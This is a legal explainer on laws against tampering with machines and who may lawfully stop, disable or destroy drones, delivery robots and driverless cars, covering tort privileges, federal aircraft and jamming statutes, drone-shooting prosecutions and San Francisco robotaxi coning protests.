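# Laws against tampering with machines and the public's ability to disable AI

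## Who may lawfully switch off a machine

Many laws punish damaging, blocking or interfering with someone else's machine. Legislatures wrote most of them with cars, telephones, fire alarms and office computers in mind, machines that did roughly what a person had just told them to. The same laws now apply to drones, driverless cars, delivery robots and AI systems that act for hours without instruction, and they largely determine who, besides the company running such a system, may stop it. Disabling a machine here includes any way of stopping it from acting, from pressing its off switch to destroying it. A machine's operator is the person or company that runs it and can normally switch it off.

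An owner or operator may switch a machine off largely at will, subject to contracts and to duties of care towards anyone who depends on it, but a stranger usually may not. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, meddling with someone's movable property is a "trespass to chattels". The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of judge-made American law, applies this term both to taking the thing from its possessor and to using or "intermeddling" with it, as set out in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Restatement 2d on Torts*. Someone who merely meddles generally owes damages only if the thing is harmed or its possessor loses the use of it for a substantial time. A passer-by who presses the off button on a delivery robot may therefore owe the operator nothing if an employee restarts it two minutes later, though criminal law can be stricter.

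### Five kinds of law that bind a stranger

Kicking in a robot's camera is property damage. The New York State Senate's *Criminal mischief in the fourth degree* gives a typical definition of the offence, which is intentionally damaging another's property without a right to do so or reasonable grounds to believe one has that right.

Switching off a machine to cause someone substantial inconvenience, such as by delaying their lunch, is tampering under the New York State Senate's *Criminal tampering in the third degree*. The prosecutor must prove that intent but need not prove any damage.

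A third group of laws protects transport and communications. Jamming the cellular link that carries the robot's instructions breaks the federal Communications Act, and many states have separate offences for interfering with airports, railways or pipelines. Under the model jury instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Criminal Mischief*, a person can tamper with an airport without damaging anything.

Guessing the password to the operator's control server and sending a stop command is unauthorised computer access. It can be a US federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and is an offence in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

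Anti-circumvention law forbids bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The American version, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, can apply even to a robot's owner, who may have to break a lock to switch off a function that the manufacturer wants left on.

Under New York's wording, some people who stop a machine need no defence. A passer-by with reasonable ground to believe that the public may press the button commits neither of the two New York offences, and one who presses it to free a trapped dog has no intent to inconvenience anybody.

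### Why tampering law also protects safety

These laws protect other people as well as owners. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Criminal mischief* has one clause for damaging property and another for tampering with it "so as to endanger person or property". New York's criminal mischief statute covers disabling equipment to stop someone from calling for emergency help. Such offences deter people from cutting brake lines, silencing smoke alarms and rewiring traffic signals.

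Laws against tampering with machines also protect off switches. The emergency stop on a factory robot is somebody's property, and a person who glues it in place or cuts the wire behind it commits much the same offence as a person who wrecks the robot. If a legislature exempted AI-controlled machines from tampering law to make them easier for the public to stop, it would also remove the penalty for sabotaging their off switches. An exemption that depends on the person's purpose avoids this, but a jury would have to determine that purpose afterwards.

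### When a stranger may act anyway

Most of the exceptions are privileges, which are legal permissions to do, in stated circumstances, what would otherwise be a crime or a civil wrong. Judges developed them long ago in disputes over docks, dogs and fences.

Consent is the plainest legal ground for switching off someone else's machine. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template that influenced 34 state criminal codes, consent is a defence when it removes an element of the offence or prevents the harm that the offence exists to prevent. Consent obtained by force, or by the kind of deception the offence targets, does not count. An operator who fits a red button marked "emergency stop" to the outside of a robot consents to strangers pressing it in an emergency, but not to their taking the robot home. CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts* explains that a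 person who exceeds the scope of consent may be liable.

The Code's self-defence rule permits force against another person when the defender believes it immediately necessary for protection against that person's unlawful force on the present occasion. A robot is not a person, and if it malfunctions there may be no unlawful force. The defence for damaging a robot therefore comes from a different section of the Code, which applies the privileges of tort law to property crimes. This is, if anything, better for the defender. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, take it as obvious that people may use force against an actual physical attack by a robot. In a shorter piece for The Volokh Conspiracy, *Self-defense against overflying drones*, they argue that because a robot is mere property, people may often do things to it that would be unreasonable against a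 human attacker. According to *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023), the perception of a physical threat is enough, even when the robot could not in fact have hurt anyone. Tort law requires that perception to be reasonable, while under the Code a defender who makes an honest but careless mistake can still face charges that require only carelessness.

A draft of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) lists the elements of defence of property. The intruder must have no legal privilege to intrude. The defender must first ask the intruder to stop, unless asking would be useless or dangerous or would come too late, and must reasonably believe that nothing milder will work. The means must be proportionate to the interest at stake and unlikely to kill or seriously injure. The draft concerns force against people, and asking an unattended robot to stop will usually be useless.

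Whether someone may lawfully damage a machine to protect property depends largely on proportion. Froomkin and Colangelo describe the test as close to a cost-benefit analysis in which the defender may not, in general, do more harm than the threatened property is worth, with some allowance for haste. A robot that rolls across a lawn and leaves no mark has done almost no harm, so breaking it is disproportionate, and the same reasoning counts against many people who shoot at drones. Froomkin told an interviewer for GE that, under this rule, the fancier a drone looks, the less right anyone has to damage it. The robotics scholar Ryan Calo was more discouraging in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, remarking that tort law generally "frowns on self-help", which means protecting oneself or one's property directly instead of through the police or a court.

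### Necessity, and who pays

The necessity defense covers people who damage or use property, even though that property may not have caused the danger. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Necessity* divides the tort rules into public and private necessity. Public necessity applies when someone acts to prevent an imminent disaster to the community, and private necessity applies when the imminent harm threatens particular people or their property. In both cases, the person must actually and reasonably believe that action is needed, and must act reasonably.

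Public and private necessity differ in whether the person who causes the damage must pay for it. Public necessity is a complete defence at common law, though a statute or constitution may still require compensation, sometimes only from the government. Lee (2015) argues that the government must pay for property it destroys in an emergency even when the emergency gravely limits its ability to pay. Someone who relies on private necessity must pay for any actual damage. In the classic case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock through a storm. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that this was prudent but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock.

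Liability depends partly on whether the machine is the source of the danger. A person who smashes a robot that is crushing a child's leg is defending the child, and owes nothing if the force was reasonable. If a neighbour's medical device has lost power and someone smashes an idle robot to get its battery, they have a good case for private necessity but must still pay for the robot.

Under private necessity, a possessor of land may not resist someone who enters to escape serious harm, though that person may later have to pay for any damage. In *Rossi v. DelDuca* (1962), an eight-year-old girl ran from a strange dog onto a field, where two Great Danes attacked her. Their owner argued that she was trespassing and so could not recover under the state's dog-bite statute. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld her verdict because a jury could find that she had entered to escape serious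 harm. UBC Wiki reports significant uncertainty over whether private necessity is a defence at all in England and Canada. English criminal law is more generous to people who damage property in order to protect other property. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, they have a lawful excuse if they honestly believe that the need is immediate and the means reasonable, even if the belief is unjustified.

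### Ending a nuisance by one's own hand

Suppose the robot parks across the only ramp into a shop every morning. Nobody is in danger, so self-defence and necessity are of little use, but the shopkeeper may be able to claim that the robot is a nuisance. A nuisance is private if it unreasonably disturbs someone's use of their land, and public if it unreasonably interferes with a right that the public shares, such as passage along a street. Ending a nuisance is called abatement, and Wactor, in *Self-Help* (1982), found that American courts still allowed people to abate nuisances themselves.

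To use this privilege, a person must have a good claim in nuisance. For a public nuisance, that means having suffered particular damage beyond what everyone else suffers. They should normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, use no more force than necessary, and keep the peace. For example, the current *California Code, Civil Code*, as published by FindLaw, allows a specially injured person to remove a public nuisance or, if necessary, destroy it. According to USLegal, the privilege lapses once there has been time to go to court.

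Wactor's cases show how uneven the results can be. In *Herman v. Cardon* (1976), Arizona landowners broke up 29.5 feet of kerb that the state had built without authority across the access to their lots. The Arizona Supreme Court approved, reasoning that an obstruction to daily life could not wait for ordinary legal process. In *Holleman v. Tulsa* (1945), a lawyer crossed the road and tore up an illegal rooms-to-let sign in front of a house where two elderly women lived. He had given no notice, and the court thought him a bully. He paid an $18 fine plus $2 in costs for malicious mischief. Wactor observed that the fine was cheaper than a lawsuit, but thought the lawyer should have won.

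A person who acts in self-defence usually keeps the privilege even if they were reasonably mistaken about a physical threat. At common law, abatement has no such protection, so someone who disables a machine in the reasonable but mistaken belief that it is a nuisance is liable for the damage. That risk is a serious deterrent when a machine is complicated and its harm is hard to see from outside.

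### Escaping conviction and still owing money

An acquittal does not settle the operator's claim for damages. The Model Penal Code provides expressly that a criminal justification leaves civil remedies intact.

| Ground for acting | Effect on a criminal charge | Effect on the operator's civil claim |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Usually defeats it, within the scope of the consent | Bars it, within the same scope |
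| Self-defence, defence of others | Defeats it | Bars it if belief and force were reasonable |
| Defence of property | Defeats it if the response was proportionate | Bars it on the same condition |
| Public necessity | Defeats it where the state recognises the defence | Bars it, though a government may have to pay |
| Private necessity | Defeats it where the state recognises the defence | Leaves compensation owing for actual damage |
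| Self-help abatement | Can defeat it if the nuisance was real | Bars it if the nuisance was real and the force necessary |

The necessity rows need a warning because, according to Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity*, the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and the states that did enact one restricted it. Law students learn section 3.02 of the Code, "choice of evils", as the standard rule, but Hoffheimer calls it "bad law almost everywhere". The section justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the offence exists to prevent, provided that no law already deals with the specific situation and the legislature has not plainly excluded the defence. A person who is careless in judging the need, or in creating it, can again face charges that require only carelessness. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice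 of evils* follows the Code closely but adds that the harm must be imminent. An imminence requirement makes the defence much harder for anyone who stops an AI system over a danger some years off, a problem that protesters who blockaded OpenAI's offices had reason to consider.

It is also unclear how far the old privileges apply to newer statutes. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Orin Kerr disagreed about this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Rhetoric of Opposition to Self-Help*. Volokh pointed out that courts allow self-defence under the federal assault statute although its text contains no such exception, so the lack of one in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act proves little. Kerr replied that a federal defence depends on what Congress intended for the particular offence. He doubted that anyone in Congress had heard of hacking back, which means entering or disrupting an attacker's computers,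 when it passed the Act in 1986. Kerr conceded that both were guessing, for lack of cases. A person deciding whether to send a stop command to someone else's server would be unwise to rely on Volokh's view.

### Four meanings of "a right to disable"

People who want the public to have a right to disable AI can mean several different things by "right". In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word for legal relations with quite different consequences, and he distinguished those relations. The delivery robot and a passer-by can illustrate four of them.

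A *liberty* (Hohfeld called it a privilege) to press the stop button means only that the passer-by wrongs nobody by pressing it. The operator may still move the button out of reach or build the next model without one. Most of the exceptions above are liberties, and Froomkin told GE that the so-called right of self-defence "is actually a privilege".

A *claim* puts a duty on someone else. If the passer-by has a claim against the operator, the operator must fit a working button or stop the robot on request. Private necessity combines a liberty with a modest claim. In the Rossi girl's case, for example, the possessor had a duty to let her onto the field. By the same reasoning, an attendant who shoves away a person trying to halt the robot before it hits a child commits a battery.

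A *power* is an ability to change other people's legal position. A city inspector with the power to order a delivery robot off the pavement can make its later deliveries unlawful without touching the machine. California lets public bodies and officers abate a public nuisance when a law authorises them (Justia, *2009 California Civil Code*, 2009).

A person has an *immunity* when somebody else lacks the power to change that person's legal position. This differs from the everyday sense of the word, which is usually protection from lawsuits. If the passer-by's liberty comes with an immunity, the operator cannot cancel it with a sticker announcing that everyone who approaches the robot agrees not to touch it. The same California code provides, for example, that no lapse of time can legalise a public nuisance that obstructs a public right, so an operator who has blocked a pavement for ten years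 has gained no right to keep blocking it.

Anyone drafting a new right to disable machines has to choose among these options. A liberty to switch off a machine burdens operators least, but it is of little use if the machine has no off button.

### Pausing, disconnecting and destroying

How a person stops the machine matters as much as why, because the privileges allow no more harm than the danger reasonably calls for. Pausing it is the easiest to justify, since the machine stays intact and the operator can restart it. Disconnecting it, by pulling out its battery or cutting its network link, is harder to justify because it keeps control from the operator for longer and may lose data. Destroying it is the hardest to justify because it is permanent.

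In *Barton-Barnes, Inc. v. State* (1992), the New York Appellate Division applied the principle to a car. In 1981 a transformer fire spread toxic chemicals through a state office building in Binghamton and contaminated a leased car in the basement. The state seized the car, tried to clean it and eventually disposed of it. The judges accepted that public necessity excused the seizure. But because officials had believed that cleaning might be enough, the state had to prove that it had made reasonable efforts to clean the car before disposing of it. The only detail it could give was that someone had once used a common household cleaner, so it had to pay for the car. A city that impounds a dangerous robot, and thinks a software fix might make it safe, would face a similar burden if it destroyed the robot.

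The order is only a guide, because the harm that follows is what counts. Pausing a driverless car in a tunnel may be worse than wrecking an empty one in a field. In The Volokh Conspiracy exchange, Volokh raised the case of an attack from a hijacked computer at a hospital or emergency call centre. Switching off that computer might kill someone, and the defender has no easy way of knowing this. Computer-crime law can also change the order. Using a stolen password to send a stop command may be a federal crime even though it does no physical damage, while pulling the plug on the same machine might be a misdemeanour in New York.

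## Shooting down or jamming a drone

In the United States a small drone is legally an aircraft, so anyone who damages one on purpose may face a federal charge under a law that Congress wrote with crewed planes in mind. Jamming the drone's radio link breaks a separate federal law. Neither law has an exception for people in their own gardens. It is also unsettled how far privileges such as self-defence help against a federal charge.

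### Why a drone counts as an aircraft

The federal aircraft sabotage statute, section 32 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who willfully "sets fire to, damages, destroys, disables, or wrecks" an aircraft under US jurisdiction. Congress added it in 1956 and rewrote it in 1984 to carry out an international convention on attacks against civil aviation. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine. An attempt carries the same maximum, so a person who shoots at a drone and misses can still be guilty. A threat to shoot carries up to five years if the person seems determined to carry it out.

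Section 32 does not mention drones, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, has confirmed that it covers them, according to Popular Science's *It Is A Federal Crime To Shoot Down A Drone, Says FAA*. The trade news site DroneXL (2026) reaches the same conclusion from section 31, whose definition of an aircraft covers any device made or used for flight. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2021) bases its argument on registration. Section 32 protects aircraft in the "special aircraft jurisdiction of the United States", which includes civil aircraft registered under a particular chapter of federal law. The drone registration rules rest on that same chapter, so a registered drone is a protected aircraft. On this reading a few unregistered drones might fall outside the statute, but a person on the ground cannot tell whether a drone is registered.

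A prosecutor has little to prove beyond a deliberate act and a damaged or disabled aircraft. Several other clauses of section 32 require a likely danger to the aircraft's safety, but the clause on damaging and disabling does not. *Destruction Of Aircraft* (1999), an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors, explains that such acts "can have no other result" than endangering the aircraft. That is a fair assumption about a plane full of passengers, but it means that disabling a quadcopter over an empty field can be a felony punishable by up to 20 years in prison even if nobody was at risk.

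### Whom prosecutors charge

Federal prosecutors have rarely used section 32 against people who shoot at drones. Fox Rothschild described an October 2021 Florida indictment as the first for shooting one down. That July, sheriff's deputies were searching a business property in Mount Dora after a burglary when gunfire from next door destroyed their drone. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida reported in *Lake County Convicted Felon Indicted for Illegal Firearm Possession* (2021) that Wendell Goney admitted firing a .22 rifle and complained that drones had been "harassing" him. He had 29 felony convictions and could not lawfully own a gun.

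Goney faced up to 30 years on the drone and gun charges together. Prosecutors dropped the drone charge in exchange for a guilty plea on the gun charge, as Reason's *Florida Man Sentenced to 4 Years in Federal Prison* reports, and he had to pay the sheriff more than $29,000 for a new drone. His four-year sentence was for possessing the rifle, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Multi-Convicted Felon Sentenced To Four Years In Federal Prison* (2024).

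Later defendants did plead guilty to attacking a drone. In 2023, Rogelio Rodriguez-Salas fired a handgun at an Albuquerque police drone that was tracking him while he had a stolen vehicle. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, announced his 117-month sentence in *U.S. Attorney's Office Secures Sentencing of Mexican National for Attempted Aircraft Destruction* (2025), but the sentence also covered fentanyl dealing, two gun offences and illegal re-entry.

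Justin Kress's case better shows the penalty for the drone offence alone. In March 2025 Kress shot at a sheriff's drone that was watching his rural Florida property while deputies tried to arrest him for damaging fences. He was sentenced to 15 months in prison for attempted destruction of an aircraft and had to pay $8,200 (Green, *Ocala man receives 15-month prison sentence for shooting at police drone*). A Missouri man, Franklin Brownlee, has also faced a federal charge of attempting to destroy a sheriff's drone, along with gun and threat charges, according to DroneXL (2025).

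All four men were accused of attacking police drones. People who shoot privately owned drones have tended to face state charges, if any. In Minnesota in 2020, a man shot down a $1,900 drone with a shotgun while its pilot was filming a poultry plant. The sheriff's department charged him with criminal damage to property and reckless discharge of a weapon (Reagan, 2020, *Minnesota Man Arrested in Drone Shooting*). A Long Island man accused of shooting a drone faced similar state charges. *Unfriendly skies*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's report on that case, called federal prosecution unlikely.

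Fox Rothschild attributed the difference to prosecutors' limited time and wide discretion. A householder with a clean record who shoots a hobbyist's drone is therefore much more likely to face a county prosecutor than a federal one. But federal prosecutors can change their priorities without Congress's approval, and a householder may not know whose drone it is. In June 2026, a sheriff's drone searching for a bear in Lee County, Florida, filmed a man firing a BB gun at the drone. Deputies arrested him, and the sheriff's office pointed out that firing at a drone is a federal crime. DroneXL expected such cases to end in a criminal record and seized equipment far more often than in a prison sentence near 20 years.

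### Why jamming is illegal even at home

Pilots control most small drones by radio. A jammer drowns out the signal with noise, which may make the drone land, fly home or drift. Jamming may not affect a drone that is following a stored route by itself.

Two sections of the Communications Act prohibit jamming a drone. Section 302a bans making, importing, selling or operating jammers, and section 333 bans willfully or maliciously interfering with licensed or authorised radio communications. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces both, and its public alert (FCC, 2020) warned that there is no exemption for use in a home, business, classroom or vehicle. Offenders risk large fines, seizure of the equipment and prison. A separate criminal statute protects satellite signals, including GPS, so interfering with a drone's satellite navigation is also illegal. The FCC has enforced these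 rules against small businesses. CommLawCenter (2020) reports that a Dallas wholesaler was fined $22,000 for operating a device to block mobile phone signals.

The ban is strict because a jammer rarely affects only its target. A jammer that makes a drone fly home may also stop neighbours from calling an ambulance. Congress added section 333 in 1990 after deliberate interference with amateur and maritime radio increased, according to the FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026). That ruling permits companies to test counter-drone jammers only if they hold an experimental authorisation, control both the jammer and the drone, and cause no harmful interference to anyone else. The equipment must also be intended for government use, so a homeowner could not lawfully practise jamming their own drone.

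Pausing a machine is usually easier to justify than destroying it, but jamming is an exception. Jamming a drone is an offence even if the drone lands undamaged.

### Two lawsuits over downed drones

Drone owners can also sue. In *Joe v. McBay*, a 2015 California case, McBay had his son shoot down a neighbour's six-rotor drone. The two sides disagreed about whose land it was over. The small-claims court in Stanislaus County found for the drone's owner because McBay had acted unreasonably "regardless of whether it was over his property or not". Froomkin objected to that last point in *Drone Shooting in the News* (2015). He thought McBay plainly ought to pay if the drone was outside his land. If it was trespassing, Froomkin thought the answer should depend on what McBay reasonably believed the drone was doing and on whether the shot or the crash could have hurt anybody. A small-claims ruling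 binds no other court, so it is weak evidence of what a judge elsewhere would decide.

*Boggs v. Merideth*, a dispute between a landowner's privacy and federal control of airspace, could have produced a more authoritative answer. In 2015 William Merideth of Kentucky, who called himself the "drone slayer", shot down a drone belonging to John David Boggs. According to WDRB, the flight track showed the drone hovering near Merideth's home for about 30 seconds at more than 200 feet. Boggs denied that it had dropped to 10 feet or been used to watch anyone's daughter. He sued in federal court for $1,500 and asked the court to declare that his drone was an aircraft in US airspace and that landowners may not shoot at drones there.

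The court never chose between them, because Russell (2017), in *Boggs v. Merideth*, dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge tosses suit against property owner who shot down hovering drone*, the judge regarded it as essentially an ordinary state tort claim, which would normally belong in state court. The ruling gave landowners no right to shoot and left open how low a drone must fly before it trespasses, which often determines whether defence of property is available.

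### Does ignorance about a drone excuse shooting it?

Froomkin and Colangelo based their theory of self-defence against robots on this sort of uncertainty. The privileges of tort law depend largely on what a person reasonably believes about a threat. Someone who sees an unfamiliar drone usually cannot tell whether it carries a weapon or a camera, what it will do next, or how much it cost. They also cannot easily judge how high it is flying or know how far up their property extends. If an ordinary person in that position would fear the worst, acting on that fear may be reasonable even when the drone is harmless. The law will therefore tend to excuse more force when people know less about robots.

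They take the argument furthest on privacy. In their piece for The Volokh Conspiracy, they proposed that people should have quite broad scope to defend their privacy themselves. A court cannot help in time, because the drone will be long gone. The victim also cannot know what the operator will do with the pictures, so weighing the harm against the price of the drone is close to guesswork. They accepted that violent self-help might at first be reasonable even where no privacy threat existed, as long as the risk to bystanders was small.

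Froomkin and Colangelo thought that shooting at a drone in a city would hardly ever be reasonable unless the drone threatened a person or perhaps some uniquely valuable object. Even in the countryside, they thought, a drone merely flying over someone's land would not justify damaging it. They were writing mainly about civil liability, and acknowledged that federal, state or local drone regulations may override the common law.

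Their remedies aim to make self-help less reasonable by making robots easier to understand. They would ban armed robots outright, removing one of the worst dangers a person might fear. Mobile robots would carry lights, warning markings and a registered identification number, and drones would also carry a radio chip. The markings would show whether a robot had a camera or could record sound. A legislature could then allow reasonable self-defence against robots by default, but presume that force was unreasonable against a robot carrying a standard declaration that it was harmless. A false declaration would count as fraud or worse. They conceded that cheating could ruin the scheme, because people who cannot trust the markings have good reason to treat every drone as a threat.

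Parts of this programme now exist. The United States registers drones, and federal rules require many of them to identify themselves by radio. A 2025 Florida law prohibits altering a drone to defeat this identification, much as Froomkin and Colangelo wanted penalties for altering a robot's number. But a person who knows who owns the drone overhead may still not know whether its camera is running.

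Ryan Calo saw less room for self-help. In a press comment reposted by Stanford CIS, he said that a person would probably need to face a physical threat to themselves, someone else or "maybe" property before they could destroy a drone without fearing a counterclaim. He did not include threats to privacy. Calo and the two authors therefore agree about drones that attack or merely pass over, and differ mainly about drones that spy.

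Calo's view seems more likely to prove correct. Froomkin and Colangelo were partly arguing for what the law should be, and they tied the broadest privilege to a period when drones were new and alarming. As drones become familiar, a person who mistakes a delivery or survey drone for a dangerous intruder will find it harder to argue that the mistake was reasonable.

### Who may lawfully bring a drone down

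Even police officers needed an act of Congress before they could do what Merideth did without legal risk. Disabling a drone could violate the aircraft sabotage statute, taking control of it could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and intercepting its signals could violate the wiretapping laws. In 2018 Congress exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security from several of these laws when they protect certain facilities. The Departments of Defense and Energy have similar powers.

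The SAFER SKIES Act gave state and local police the authority to shoot down or jam drones. It became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. It covers police and prison officers who face a credible drone threat to people, large public gatherings, critical infrastructure, prisons or other facilities.

Officers must meet demanding conditions before they can disable a drone. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two certificates. An officer can earn the first, for detecting drones and warning their operators, through an online course. The second, for disrupting, seizing or destroying drones, generally requires two weeks at an FBI centre in Alabama. Contractors cannot qualify for either. Before acting, an officer must find a credible threat, and the response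 must be proportionate. The agency needs a signed operations plan and approved equipment. It must notify the FBI's centre in advance, tell the FAA within five minutes of activating its system, and report any drone it brings down within 48 hours. By 1 July 2026, the centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies.

Whether these officers may jam drones is also disputed. The Act lists the laws that certified officers may disregard, including section 32 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it omits section 333. In July 2026, an FCC bureau concluded in *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026) that section 333 does not bind local officers working under federal supervision. The bureau reasoned that the section applies to every "person", that this word does not include the federal government, and that the officers share the government's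 immunity. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that the FCC cannot grant an exemption that Congress left out, and that the immunity covers only agents of the federal government, whereas local police act independently.

CTIA's argument about the list is reasonable, but the Act expressly authorises officers to interfere with the radio signals that control a drone, and Congress is unlikely to have authorised jamming while intending it to remain illegal. The FCC's temporary permission for police to use the necessary frequencies lasts only 180 days, from 2 July 2026 until the end of December.

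### Florida's abandoned "reasonable force" bill

Private citizens have none of these powers. Florida came close to creating a state-law privilege for them in 2025. A Florida Senate *Committee Amendment* (2025) to Senate Bill 1422 would have let people with a reasonable expectation of privacy on their own land use "reasonable force" to stop a drone flying below 500 feet from unlawfully watching them. The bill did not define reasonable force. PetaPixel's *Florida Bill Could Let Homeowners Shoot Down Spying Drones* (2025) contrasted the proposal with the FAA's warning that a drone hit by gunfire could crash and hurt people or damage property.

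The Senate shelved the bill on 24 April 2025. According to DroneDJ's *Florida Legislature passes law restricting where you can fly your drone*, senators unanimously passed a less controversial House bill in its place. That bill became law without the reasonable-force clause. It punishes the drone's operator instead. A Florida Senate summary lists a criminal penalty for unlawful drone surveillance and a heavier one for intentionally distributing the results.

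If the clause had passed, it could have protected a resident from state charges and perhaps from a lawsuit by the drone's owner. It could not have repealed section 32, since a state cannot authorise what a federal statute forbids. A resident who relied on the clause would have avoided federal charges only if prosecutors chose not to bring them.

### A drone over a suburban garden

Suppose a camera drone hovers 40 feet above a suburban garden for three minutes while a woman sunbathes there. It is unarmed and comes no closer, but she reasonably believes it is filming her. The table lists the main legal risks of four ways she could respond.

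| Response | Possible federal offence | Possible state offence | What she may owe the drone's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the police | None | None, if her report is honest | Nothing |
| Netting the drone | Disabling an aircraft | Criminal mischief if it breaks | Repairs, or more if she keeps it |
| Jamming it | Operating a jammer, interfering with radio, perhaps disabling an aircraft | Tampering | The damage if it crashes |
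| Shooting it | Destroying an aircraft, or attempting to | Criminal damage, reckless discharge of a weapon | The drone's value, plus any harm to others |

Calling the police is safe, but the drone will probably have left before an officer arrives, and the officer is unlikely to be one of the few certified to bring it down. Even if the officer is certified, a hovering camera may not count as a credible threat under the SAFER SKIES Act. The police can still look for the operator, which is more useful in a state such as Florida that punishes the surveillance itself. The person being watched can help them by filming the drone and noting when it leaves and in which direction.

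A net is the least risky way for her to stop the drone herself, though that does not make it lawful. Once the net stops the rotors, she has disabled an aircraft, even if it lands unharmed. But a net endangers the neighbours much less than a shotgun does, and the federal convictions of Rodriguez-Salas and Kress both involved gunfire. If she returns the drone promptly and intact, its owner will have little loss to claim for. Froomkin and Colangelo's privacy argument would also be strongest here, because she has used mild means against a drone that appears to be spying.

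A resident who believes a drone is spying on her should not try to jam it. Importing a jammer may be an offence even if she never switches it on, and she cannot confine the interference to her own property. The most likely penalty is a fine, but jamming could also stop a neighbour from reaching the emergency services, and her belief that the drone was spying would be a poor justification for that.

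Shooting down the drone is the worst option. In a suburb, even Froomkin and Colangelo would call it unreasonable, because the falling pellets or the drone could hit someone. Federal prosecutors also usually ignore people who shoot down private drones, but they charge those who shoot down law enforcement drones, such as a sheriff's.

If the drone instead dived at a child, knocking it away with a rake would be ordinary defence of another person. Calo would expect tort law to protect her, as would Froomkin and Colangelo. Section 32 has no express exception even for this, so she would depend on a court to read such a defence into the statute.

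## Stopping a driverless car

In 2023 anyone with a traffic cone could stop a robotaxi, or driverless taxi. Federal law also treats people who disable cars more leniently than people who disable drones. Section 33 of title 18, which follows the aircraft sabotage statute, protects commercial motor vehicles used in interstate commerce and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. But it applies only to someone who intends to endanger the people on board or recklessly disregards human life. A person who harmlessly stops an empty robotaxi therefore has to worry mainly about state law, which is unclear in California. California has created an official way to stop and move these cars, but only police, firefighters and other officials can use it.

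### Traffic cones in San Francisco

By the summer of 2023, two companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco: Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that in July an activist group called Safe Street Rebel posted a TikTok video showing how to disable the cars by placing a cone on the bonnet. The car then stays still until somebody removes the cone.

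Mission Local (2023) described one outing on Saturday 8 July, the group's fourth in a week. Four cyclists met at a park at about 9:30 p.m. with cones in their front baskets. By 10:40 they had reached their third and last target, a Cruise car.

The activists thought the cars were unsafe and drew resources away from public transport. State officials were then considering whether to let the companies expand, and one activist told KSL TV that regulators should listen to the people affected (*San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*). The city's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in which driverless cars got in their way, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Both companies answered that their cars were far safer than human drivers.

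Waymo called the coning "vandalism", but no one seems to have been prosecuted for coning alone. The state approved the expansion in August. In October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. The suspension took every driverless Cruise car off the state's roads, whereas the cones had held up a few at a time. Cruise has since lost those permits, according to a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Transportation (2026).

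### Fireworks and slashed tyres

Later attacks did lasting damage. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set a Waymo on fire with fireworks, and a 14-year-old boy faced criminal charges, according to Latest News Todays' *San Francisco person accused of slashing tires of robotaxis*. Prosecutors also charged one person over 17 tyre slashings that year. KQED's *Man Charged in 17 Waymo Tire Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras* explains that the cars' cameras helped identify the suspect. Waymo said some of the cars had passengers. In June 2025 people burned several more Waymos during protests in Los Angeles.

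Existing law easily covers all this. California's vandalism statute, section 594 of the Penal Code, punishes anyone who maliciously defaces, damages or destroys another's property, and damage of $400 or more can make the offence a felony. Setting fire to a car can also be arson. These laws apply even if the car has no driver. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, described the tyre slashings as "the destruction of other people's property".

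### Is a cone on the bonnet a crime?

Once somebody removes the cone, the car works as well as it did before. "Vandalism", Waymo's word for coning, is therefore a poor description unless the cone damages the car, for example by scratching the paint.

A prosecutor would do better with section 10852 of the California Vehicle Code, which forbids wilfully injuring or tampering with a vehicle, or breaking or removing part of it, without the owner's consent. In ordinary speech, someone who deliberately makes a car unable to drive has tampered with it. A defence lawyer would answer that "injuring", "breaking" and "removing" all describe physical changes to the vehicle, and that a cone resting on the bonnet makes no such change. The prosecutor probably has the better argument, because a cone stops a driverless car as surely as disconnecting its battery would. But the law is unclear enough that a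 district attorney with limited time might prefer to prosecute more obvious cases of tampering, such as tyre slashing.

California also makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully and maliciously obstruct other people's movement along a street. Putting a cone on a robotaxi may well do that if the car is in a traffic lane, but not if it is in a parking bay. The protesters could argue that a human driver would have got out and removed the cone in seconds, and that the company is partly to blame for any longer delay.

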